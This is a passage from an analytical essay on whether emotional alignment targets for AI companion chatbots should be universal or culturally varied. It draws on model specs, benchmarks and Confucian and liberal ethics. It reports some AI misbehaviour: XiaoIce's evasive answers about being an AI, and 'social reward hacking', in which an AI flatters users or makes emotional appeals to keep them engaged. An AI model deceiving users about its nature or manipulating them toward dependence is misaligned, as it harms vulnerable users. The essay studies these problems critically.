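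Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that allows Claude to play a character with another name but forbids it from ever denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. XiaoIce's evasive answer when asked whether it is an AI would be hard to reconcile with the constitution's ban on deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a person.

Companion companies have had different aims. XiaoIce's raters rewarded replies that kept the conversation going. Scatter Lab trains Zeta on users' choices, so its target for the model is only partly written down. OpenAI has publicly committed not to optimise its models for revenue or for time spent on its service that doesn't benefit users.

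### From a document to a reply

To train a model to meet a written target, a developer can start by writing examples of good and bad replies. In one example in the 2025 Spec, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The acceptable reply acknowledges that the connection feels strong and asks whether there have been times when it didn't hold. The unacceptable reply agrees with the user. When the user adds that the experience is stressful, the acceptable reply also suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

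People or AI models then grade new replies. An AI grader receives the written principle and two replies, and picks the one that follows it better. The model that learns to predict these choices, known as a reward model, gives each reply a score *r*. In a common version, the probability that a grader prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

A reply that graders choose more often gets a higher score, and further training favours high scores.

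Suppose 100 people each compare an effusive reply with a restrained one. Eighty live in one country, where 70% prefer the effusive reply, and twenty live in another, where only 30% do. The effusive reply wins 62 votes (56 + 6) to 38, which gives it a score about 0.49 higher. The chatbot will become more effusive with everyone, although most graders in the second country preferred the restrained reply.

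With 50 graders from each country, the vote would be tied and the scores equal. That would be fairer, but it still would not give each group the tone it prefers. To do that, the reward model would need to use something that differs between the conversations, such as their language or what the user has asked for, and have enough ratings for each kind of conversation to learn from.

AI graders have this problem too. They are also trained on human writing and ratings, and a principle such as "be supportive" doesn't specify what support sounds like.

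### Norms in the examples and the experts

In the 2025 Spec's example replies to people at risk of suicide, the assistant gives the American helpline number, 988, and in some of them it advises people elsewhere to check with local health services. OpenAI's own guidance is that crisis resources should ideally suit the user's location. A model that learned only from these replies would have only general advice for someone in Seoul.

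The tone of the examples may also suit some users better than others. OpenAI recommends acknowledging the user's feelings openly and reinforcing positive behaviour with remarks such as "It takes a lot of strength to reach out about this." A user who values hanxu, the Chinese norm of emotional reserve, might find that embarrassing, though this would need to be tested with Chinese users. The Spec also rules out changing the subject when users discuss their mental health, but some might welcome a distraction.

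It may be even harder to agree on what counts as a delusion. OpenAI wants the assistant to affirm people's emotions without affirming "any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. A Japanese widow might write that she talks to her husband every morning at the household altar and that he gives her advice. A grader who knows the custom would probably see ordinary mourning, while one who doesn't might reward a reply that gently questions her sense of reality.

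Developers consult experts partly to avoid such mistakes. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its 2025 changes, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped Anthropic with its constitution, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. But experts from many professions may still come from only a few cultures. Even if they come from many countries, averaging their judgements could hide a disagreement about when comfort becomes dependence.

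OpenAI changed parts of the Spec in September 2025 in response to public input, and it has asked people where they disagree with the 2026 version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### What the tests have found

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested four models on emotional conversations: Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4. They wrote 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours and classified the replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral.

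All four models gave replies that reinforced companionship much more often than replies that maintained boundaries. The models also differed markedly, and the companies prioritised different kinds of behaviour in the more sensitive parts of the test. All four companies are American, so differences between the models needn't be cultural.

A reply that reinforces companionship isn't necessarily harmful. Kaffee and colleagues stress that users' wellbeing depends on emotional support as well as boundaries. Their categories also involve a judgement about how close a chatbot should be to its user, so people who disagree about that could see the same results as good or bad.

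*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaced INTIMA's original single judge with three, which rated each reply as low, medium or high on ten behaviours, including isolation, anthropomorphism and encouraging the user to stay. The most common rating decided the result. When all three ratings differed, which happened in about 1.57% of cases, another AI model, Qwen3-32B, broke the tie.

Whether that shows strong agreement depends on how often each rating occurs. If 90% of ratings were "low", 7% "medium" and 3% "high", three judges choosing at random in those proportions would all give different ratings only 1.1% of the time (6 × 0.9 × 0.07 × 0.03). Judges can also agree because they share a bias. Three judges who had all learned mainly from American conversations might all give a Japanese reply the same wrong rating.

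OpenAI has included emotional reliance in its own model tests since October 2025. It reported that an update that month to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. This reduction is relative, so it doesn't show how many responses still fell short. It also measures how well the model follows OpenAI's standard, and users with different norms might not consider every change an improvement. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the result doesn't describe what people use now.

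Anthropic has published tests of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm, and whether it tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy). A model could do well on both and still encourage dependence, for example by giving honest, careful advice every night without ever mentioning the user's friends.

Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the real conversations in Anthropic's study of how people use Claude. Claude resisted users' requests in less than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. This rate may understate how often Claude set boundaries, because a model can do what a user asks and also suggest calling a friend.

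None of these results shows how a model behaves in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. INTIMA's prompts are in English, and the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic combine all the conversations they cover. If few of those conversations were in Korean, a model could discourage dependence in English and encourage it in Korean without changing the overall figure much.

### One culture's manners, or a guess from nationality

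A chatbot can get a user's norms wrong by applying one culture's manners to everyone. Chavan and colleagues warn that emotional AI designed for a Western audience may seem jarring or even offensive elsewhere, and recommend fine-tuning models for particular regions. They argue this without having tested any models. Soul's virtual boyfriend shows that building for a region isn't enough, since some of its Chinese users complained that it ignored Chinese expectations of reserve.

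The opposite mistake is to guess someone's norms from their nationality. A chatbot that becomes formal and indirect because a woman mentions that she is Japanese is relying on a stereotype, and she may want an exuberant friend.

Nationality is a poor basis for guessing a person's values or their views of emotional support from chatbots. Taras and colleagues found that about 20% of the variation in work-related values lay between countries. Guessing a person's values from their country's average would therefore give a typical error only about 11% smaller (1 − √0.8) than using the overall average. The same calculation gives a reduction of only 2–3% for users' views of emotional support from chatbots in Amat-Lefort's survey of Western countries. Country might matter more in a survey that included East Asia, but people's own words would probably still be a better guide.

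OpenAI's new guidance on context could help with this. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. If a Japanese user has asked for blunt advice before, the model should give that more weight than her nationality.

Researchers could test for both mistakes by sending a model the same message about a lonely evening in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, then repeating each version with a stated nationality, and again with a request for a restrained or exuberant tone. If an English reply became more formal only because the user had mentioned being Japanese, the model would be guessing the user's preferred tone from nationality. If the Japanese reply read like a translation of an American one, and Japanese readers found it too familiar, the model would be applying American manners. When a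 user explicitly requests a tone, the model should give that request more weight than language or nationality.

Researchers comparing a model's replies across languages would need native speakers to judge them, because a phrase that sounds warm in English can sound theatrical when translated. They would also need to separate language from country, since someone who writes in Chinese may live in Taiwan or Singapore. Finally, they would need to score tone separately from safety, because users might welcome a calmer tone in Japanese, but a model that was slower to recognise a suicidal user in Japanese would be failing that user.

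## Can and should emotional alignment targets be universal?

A company that offers one model in many countries has to decide whether a rule such as "don't encourage dependence" should mean the same thing in all of them. The question is easier to answer in parts, because an alignment target for companions has four layers:

- protections, such as not deceiving users about being an AI, not manipulating them, and responding when they are in danger
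- thresholds, the points at which reliance counts as harmful
- permitted roles, such as partner, parent or dead relative
- style, meaning how warm, direct or formal the AI sounds

A developer can keep some of these layers the same across cultures and vary others. For example, companions designed for Brazilian and Japanese users could have all the same protections but speak in very different ways.

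### Protections

The case for the same protections everywhere rests on a feature of human psychology that doesn't depend on nationality. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that the brain responds to being liked in much the same way as it responds to material rewards. An AI that is rewarded for long conversations or high ratings can exploit this through what they call "social reward hacking", using social cues to shape what users want and believe at the expense of their long-term well-being. For example, it can flatter users or make emotional appeals to stop them from leaving.

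Kirk and colleagues base their idea of well-being on three psychological needs: autonomy (making one's own choices), competence (mastering things) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Some evidence suggests that people share these needs across cultures. *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction-Frustration Scale* summarises research on 1,051 people in China, Belgium, the United States and Peru. In all four countries, people whose needs were satisfied reported more vitality and satisfaction with life, and people whose needs were frustrated reported more symptoms of depression. The participants were about 20 years old on average, and the research did not involve AI. Still, an AI companion that cut people off from their friends would probably harm them in any of these countries.

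Human rights offer an argument for universal targets that doesn't rely on psychology. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, discusses the theologian Hans Küng's proposal for a minimal global ethic based on dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. Ideas this broad may not settle much, since people have invoked dignity both for and against care robots for older people. The philosopher Michael Walzer's "thin" rights are narrower, and include freedom from slavery and genocide. According to Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), governments accused of violating these rights seldom use culture as an excuse. Culture matters more for contested "thick" rights, though even then countries often disagree only about priorities. A chatbot's lie is far less serious than slavery, but it's similarly hard to imagine a company defending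 the lie as a local custom.

Supporters of universal protections can also point out that most of the legal regimes compared earlier require some disclosure that a chatbot is AI. Xin Yanyan told Legal Affairs Reference that a degree of global consensus already exists on five principles: transparency, doing good and avoiding harm, privacy, safety and accountability. But governments can endorse all five and still disagree about whether an adult's dependence on a chatbot is harmful.

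Agreement between laws is weak evidence that they are morally right. Legislators copy each other, and in the nineteenth century most of the world's legislatures agreed that women shouldn't vote. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, makes a related objection to replacing AI ethics with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, calling this a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem. Similarly, Japan's lack of a binding disclosure rule for AI companions doesn't make it acceptable to deceive people there.

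A better argument for honesty is that different moral traditions support it for different reasons. A liberal can argue that people can't make their own decisions about a relationship if they are wrong about what they are talking to. A Confucian can appeal to sincerity and to the "rectification of names", the principle that a title should match reality. Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, use both Confucian ideas to criticise companies that sell AI as "love" or "care". A disclosure rule would not fully meet their objection, because they think users who know the truth can still deceive themselves.

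A universal rule on honesty therefore has to be fairly narrow. It can forbid a companion from denying that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks, as Anthropic's constitution does, and still let people enjoy a romance in which the character never mentions being one.

Crisis response needs more local detail, such as the right helpline. Deciding whether to contact the family is harder, since relatives may be a person's best help or part of the danger. Which of these is true varies between households as well as countries.

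### Thresholds of dependence

Thresholds are harder to standardise because the meaning of "dependence" varies across cultures. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that culture affects when an interaction with AI becomes "sustained" or "affective", so safeguards may need to be recalibrated. Its example, the size of XiaoIce's audience, shows how widely the product spread, but not where its users would set those thresholds.

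Grief is a better example. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their designs for ending AI relationships are based on theories from Western psychology, and that ideas such as "closure" may not make sense everywhere. Wang Zhenhui, in *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, argues from Confucianism that mourners should express their grief fully but also restrain it, and that dependence on a chatbot of the dead is harmful when it upsets this balance. Wang also considers treating the chatbot as a replacement disrespectful to the person who died. By this standard, someone who talks to a simulation of his mother for ten minutes a day could be doing something wrong if he thinks of it as his mother, while someone who talks to it for longer as part of mourning her may not be.

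Western thresholds for what counts as unhealthy have changed too. According to *Conversation from Beyond the Grave?* (Elder, 2019), clinical psychologists used to encourage bereaved people to let go, but many now accept "continuing bonds" with the dead. A developer who had taken a threshold from the older textbooks would have classed these bonds as unhealthy.

Some thresholds for dependence are better than others, even though dependence has different meanings in different cultures. Coeckelbergh describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's "capabilities" as minimal commitments that hold across cultures but that people can realise in different ways. Similarly, a developer could define the harm from dependence the same way everywhere, for example as losing sleep, work or valued relationships, but use different warning signs in different cultures, as the Japanese concept of amae (accepted dependence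 on others) suggests.

The developer would still need evidence that a sign predicts harm among the product's users. A survey asking whether people disapprove of dependence wouldn't provide that evidence.

### Simulated relatives and partners

Suppose a man wants an AI copy of his dead father. *(Re)animating the ancestors* (Sparrow and Zhang, 2025) compares how Confucian, Daoist and Anglo-American ethics might judge such copies when families use them to honour their ancestors. Anglo-American philosophers mainly ask whether the father consented, who can see what the son confides, and whether the company might deceive or manipulate him. For Confucians, the main concern is filial piety, the love and respect that children owe their parents. A ritual's value comes from the attitude of the person performing it, and a talking copy could do the remembering for the son.

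These approaches can lead to opposite verdicts. If the father agreed to the copy and the son uses it as an excuse to skip the family's yearly visit to the grave, a Confucian would have a lot to object to and a liberal little. If the father never agreed, but the whole family gathers once a year to thank his copy, the Confucian may approve while the liberal worries about consent. Even the liberal answer is uncertain. Sparrow and Zhang note that people don't normally need permission to put a dead relative's photograph on the mantelpiece. Unlike a photograph, though, a copy can say things the person never said.

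Elder finds support for these copies in Xunzi, an early Confucian philosopher. Xunzi described a rite in which someone played the dead person at a banquet, accepted the offerings and gave the host a blessing. Afterwards, the host wept as if the dead person had just left. Xunzi also wanted grave goods to differ visibly from the real thing, and mourning to have a fixed end. Elder concludes that chatbots can support mourners too, depending on their design and social setting.

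Wang would make chatbots of the dead part of funeral and memorial rites. Tablets replaced the people who impersonated the dead in these rites, and portraits then replaced the tablets, so Wang thinks a digital rite could be the third such change. Western philosophers can reach a similar position without drawing on Confucius. Campbell and Liu (2025), in *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead?*, argue that talking to such a chatbot can't truly continue the old relationship but might support a continuing bond.

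Other Chinese traditions are less sympathetic to elaborate mourning. The Mohists, early rivals of the Confucians, thought lavish funerals wasted resources that the living needed. The Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi sang after his wife's death because he had come to see it as a natural change. The book named after him also warns that using machines gives people "machine hearts".

Confucians disagree even more about AI partners. The philosopher Fang Xudong defends companion robots, arguing that a machine can have the traditional wifely virtues of gentleness, obedience and loyalty without anyone oppressing a woman. Qiu and Cheng reply that early Confucians based marriage on mutual respect, and that a robot can't take on duties towards its user. They also argue that a robot can't have children or continue a family line. This last argument would also count against a childless marriage, and it doesn't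 apply to an AI friend. Qiu and Cheng do accept robots that help with housework, as long as they stay out of the couple's emotional decisions.

Confucian ethics does not clearly favour the obedient companion that Fang describes either. Zhu draws on it to argue that the ability to rebuke people for wrongdoing should be one test of whether a robot is a moral agent. A companion that routinely flattered its user would have trouble meeting that standard. Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* (2023) uses filial piety to consider how a care robot should treat older people who may be racist or abusive.

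A developer therefore can't add a "Confucian" setting for roles without taking sides in these disputes. Communities have a reasonable claim to decide some of them. A family or a temple knows what its rites mean and bears most of the consequences of changing them. The case for letting communities decide is therefore stronger for a simulated ancestor than for a rule about lying, because the person deceived can't object.

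Members of a community can disagree about which uses of AI companions are acceptable. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda, whose company later made Replika, built a chatbot from the text messages of a dead friend, Roman Mazurenko. His mother approved, but some of his friends objected. If people this close to him couldn't agree, a whole country is unlikely to agree. For adults, local custom may be a sensible default for the roles an AI companion plays, but it is a weak reason to stop someone who rejects it from choosing a different role.

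### From differing norms to differing targets

Cultural variation is easiest to defend in style, because an overly formal greeting rarely hurts anyone. Chavan and colleagues recommend adapting emotional AI to each region, but they also want regional and global legislation to protect users from exploitation.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that governance must move beyond universalist approaches because humanlike design affected people differently across countries. Their experiments are better evidence for local testing than for local standards. Suppose people trust a humanlike chatbot too much in Brazil and too little in Japan. A regulator could apply the same standard in both countries, that a chatbot shouldn't inspire more trust than is warranted, and reject the design only in Brazil. The researchers acknowledge that results from everyday chat may not apply to someone seeking support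 in a crisis.

Different norms justify different targets only if following a norm is good for the people concerned. In the first experiment, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used. That is a good reason to expect humanlike products to sell, but a much weaker reason to think they benefit people. Norms can also harm those who live under them. If a community expects daughters never to discuss family violence with outsiders, a companion should understand why a young woman is afraid to speak, but it shouldn't enforce the norm.

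### "Tell me you love me"

Some requests involve all four layers. When a user writes "tell me you love me", the wording of the reply is a matter of style, and replying as a girlfriend involves a role. Saying "I love you" every night may encourage harmful reliance, and saying it as a sincere statement may deceive the user about what an AI is.

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it, which lead to very different replies.

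An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it, though developers may add limits, for example for safety. The model would therefore explain that some people see a companion's "I love you" as harmless play, while others think a machine should never say it. This would be a bad reply to a lonely person, but it would suit someone who asked whether it is strange to want a companion to say it.

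Under steerable pluralism, a model's reply depends on a chosen attribute, such as a culture, a philosophy or a personal value. If the attribute is "playful romance", the character says it loves the user. If it is the emotional reserve that some of Soul's users wanted, the character might say, "It's late, and you have work tomorrow. Sleep well." If it is "Confucian", the reply depends on whether the developer follows Fang's interpretation of Confucianism or Qiu and Cheng's.

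*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural adaptation and personalisation as steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can turn into stereotypes, so following the user's own wishes is safer here.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population thought the model should say "I love you" and 40% thought it should refuse, the model would say it about 60% of the time. Someone who asked every evening would hear it on some nights and not others, which resembles the unpredictable rewards of a slot machine. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They recommend the approach for tasks such as simulating a population's answers to a survey.

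None of these definitions accounts for how the chatbot may change what its user wants, and therefore what the AI should be aligned with. To address this, Kirk and colleagues propose "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI with people's goals while allowing for the influence that user and AI have on each other.

On this view, the right reply depends on the history of the relationship. "I love you" may be fine for a woman who asks to hear it once while she and the AI are writing a story together, but harmful for a man who has asked every night for six months and no longer calls his sister. Kirk and colleagues would ask whether the words comfort him now but harm his well-being later, whether his wish to hear them is still his own, and whether the AI is replacing other people in his life. A model that took these questions into account might answer him kindly without claiming to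 love him, and ask how his sister is.

That reply requires the model to remember months of intimate conversation and judge how his life is going, which puts his privacy at risk and may feel intrusive. Kirk and colleagues present the questions as dilemmas and give no rule for resolving them.

Their argument also applies to whole populations. If using companion apps makes people more accepting of them, as *Tailored to you* suggests, a model aligned with a country's opinions would partly be aligned with opinions that the apps had shaped.

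### When the average misleads

Suppose attitudes to affectionate chatbots in two countries follow normal curves of equal spread, and the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The share of the two curves that overlaps is

2Φ(−0.3 / 2) = 2 × 0.44 = 0.88

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. The countries therefore overlap by about 88%. If researchers picked one person at random from each, the person from the more favourable country would be the more favourable of the two only 58% of the time.

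Suppose that everyone above the midpoint between the two countries' averages wants an affectionate companion and everyone below it wants a restrained one. A company that made affection the default in the first country and restraint the default in the second would misjudge 44% of people in each. If it used one default for both, it would misjudge 44% in one country and 56% in the other, or 50% overall if the populations were equal. National defaults would then suit only six more people in every hundred than a single default.

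National defaults would help more where the differences are larger. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, 82% of Chinese participants and 24% of European Americans preferred an AI with feelings. If the two groups were the same size, separate defaults would be wrong for about 21% of people, compared with at least 47% for a shared default. Ge's scenarios did not include companions, but the figures show why a company should check how large the difference is on a particular question before deciding whether nationality is useful.

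Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers instead of averages. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers should state whose judgements define success: everyone's, those of a country or region, or those of a subgroup. Even within Korea, a Korean company might get different answers from teenagers who use its characters and from their parents.

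The two kinds of mistake also differ in seriousness. Someone who wants affection and gets restraint will be disappointed but can change the setting, while someone who is becoming dependent and gets affection may not want to change it. A restrained default can therefore be better even where a small majority would prefer affection.

### Letting users choose

If national settings suit so many people poorly, the obvious remedy is to let each person choose their own. This works for both a reserved Brazilian and an exuberant Japanese user, and it doesn't require a theory of either culture.

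But a dependent user may choose whatever keeps him dependent. Kirk and colleagues describe a blogger who had not been looking for romance but chatted with an AI character for hours without a break and was surprised to be "so easily emotionally hijacked". If he could have adjusted the character's warmth, he might well have turned it up.

This objection is serious, but it can justify too much. Elder is suspicious of the claim that grieving people are irrational and need protection from themselves, and it is reasonable to be similarly suspicious of a company that claims to know which customers are too attached to decide. A person can depend heavily on a companion and still know that she dislikes being called "baby".

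How much freedom users should have depends on the layer. Adults can safely control most aspects of style, and a bad choice is usually easy to reverse. They should be able to choose roles too, though a company could reasonably check in with someone who has talked to a simulated husband all night. The protections should stay in place whatever the user chooses. If a man wants a character that sulks when he leaves, the company can allow this as play, but the character should stop when he makes clear he really wants to go.

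Users could also make some decisions in advance. A user might decide in the afternoon that the companion should say good night at midnight, and the app could make him wait a day before undoing the limit. This relies on his own judgement, which is probably better in the afternoon than at 2 a.m. Kirk and colleagues similarly suggest helping users notice patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Letting users set limits would do little for those who never set one, and the default matters most for them.

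Experiments can test whether people's preference for warmth comes partly from using chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to a relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions. The researchers used a "steering vector", a numerical adjustment to the model's internal workings, to control how strongly the AI sought a relationship. Researchers could run the same trial in several countries to find out whether exposure changes people's preferences more in some than in others.

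### Who speaks for a culture

Governments and companies can present their own interests as culture. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warns that bad actors can appeal to local culture to justify disregarding important values. For example, they may claim that the culture has no tradition of privacy or that it approves of state intervention. The Carnegie Council article quotes a similar complaint about a "convenient selection of modernity, merely pleasing power elites". A company that profits from long conversations could likewise claim that its local users expect clingy characters.

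Scholars can also mistake one group's view for that of a whole tradition. Qiu and Cheng accuse Fang of treating what men want from a wife as a universal ideal. They cite a survey in which 35.3% of Chinese women aged 18 to 29, and 33.3% of men, preferred companion robots for emotional bonds without sex. The difference is too small to support their claim that women want this more than men do. But the survey suggests that many people of both sexes want something other than the obedient wife in Fang's account.

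Universal standards are also written by particular people, whose culture and interests can shape them. Coeckelbergh notes that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and that critics see the export of their norms as a form of imperialism. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many language models lean towards the views of white, wealthy, liberal Americans. A Japanese user of ChatGPT can't override its rule on real-world ties, which an American company wrote. Companies can also present a commercial interest as human nature. Kirk and colleagues quote the head of Replika asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that "never criticises you".

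Who wrote a standard is a reason to examine it, but doesn't settle whether it is right. Wong doesn't reject human rights, but argues that the human rights approach to AI has to take cultural values into account. A more useful question is whether the people who live with a rule can object to it. A claim about Chinese culture would be more convincing if Chinese users could criticise the companion rules without wondering whether their posts would be removed. OpenAI's users can complain freely, but they have no vote on its Model Spec.

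Philosophers such as Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro want cultures to find shared standards through dialogue, without assuming that any one culture is right. Coeckelbergh sympathises but doubts that this can succeed while governments are competing over AI. As a fallback, he suggests a contract. Countries could agree on a few rules because all of them would be worse off with none, even if they never agreed on the reasons behind the rules.

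That argument works better for weapons than for companions, because a Korean teenager's dependence on a chatbot does little harm to Japan. Companies may have a stronger incentive than governments to adopt common protections, since a company that already has to build an honest companion for one country would probably find it cheaper to sell the same one elsewhere than to maintain a separate dishonest version.
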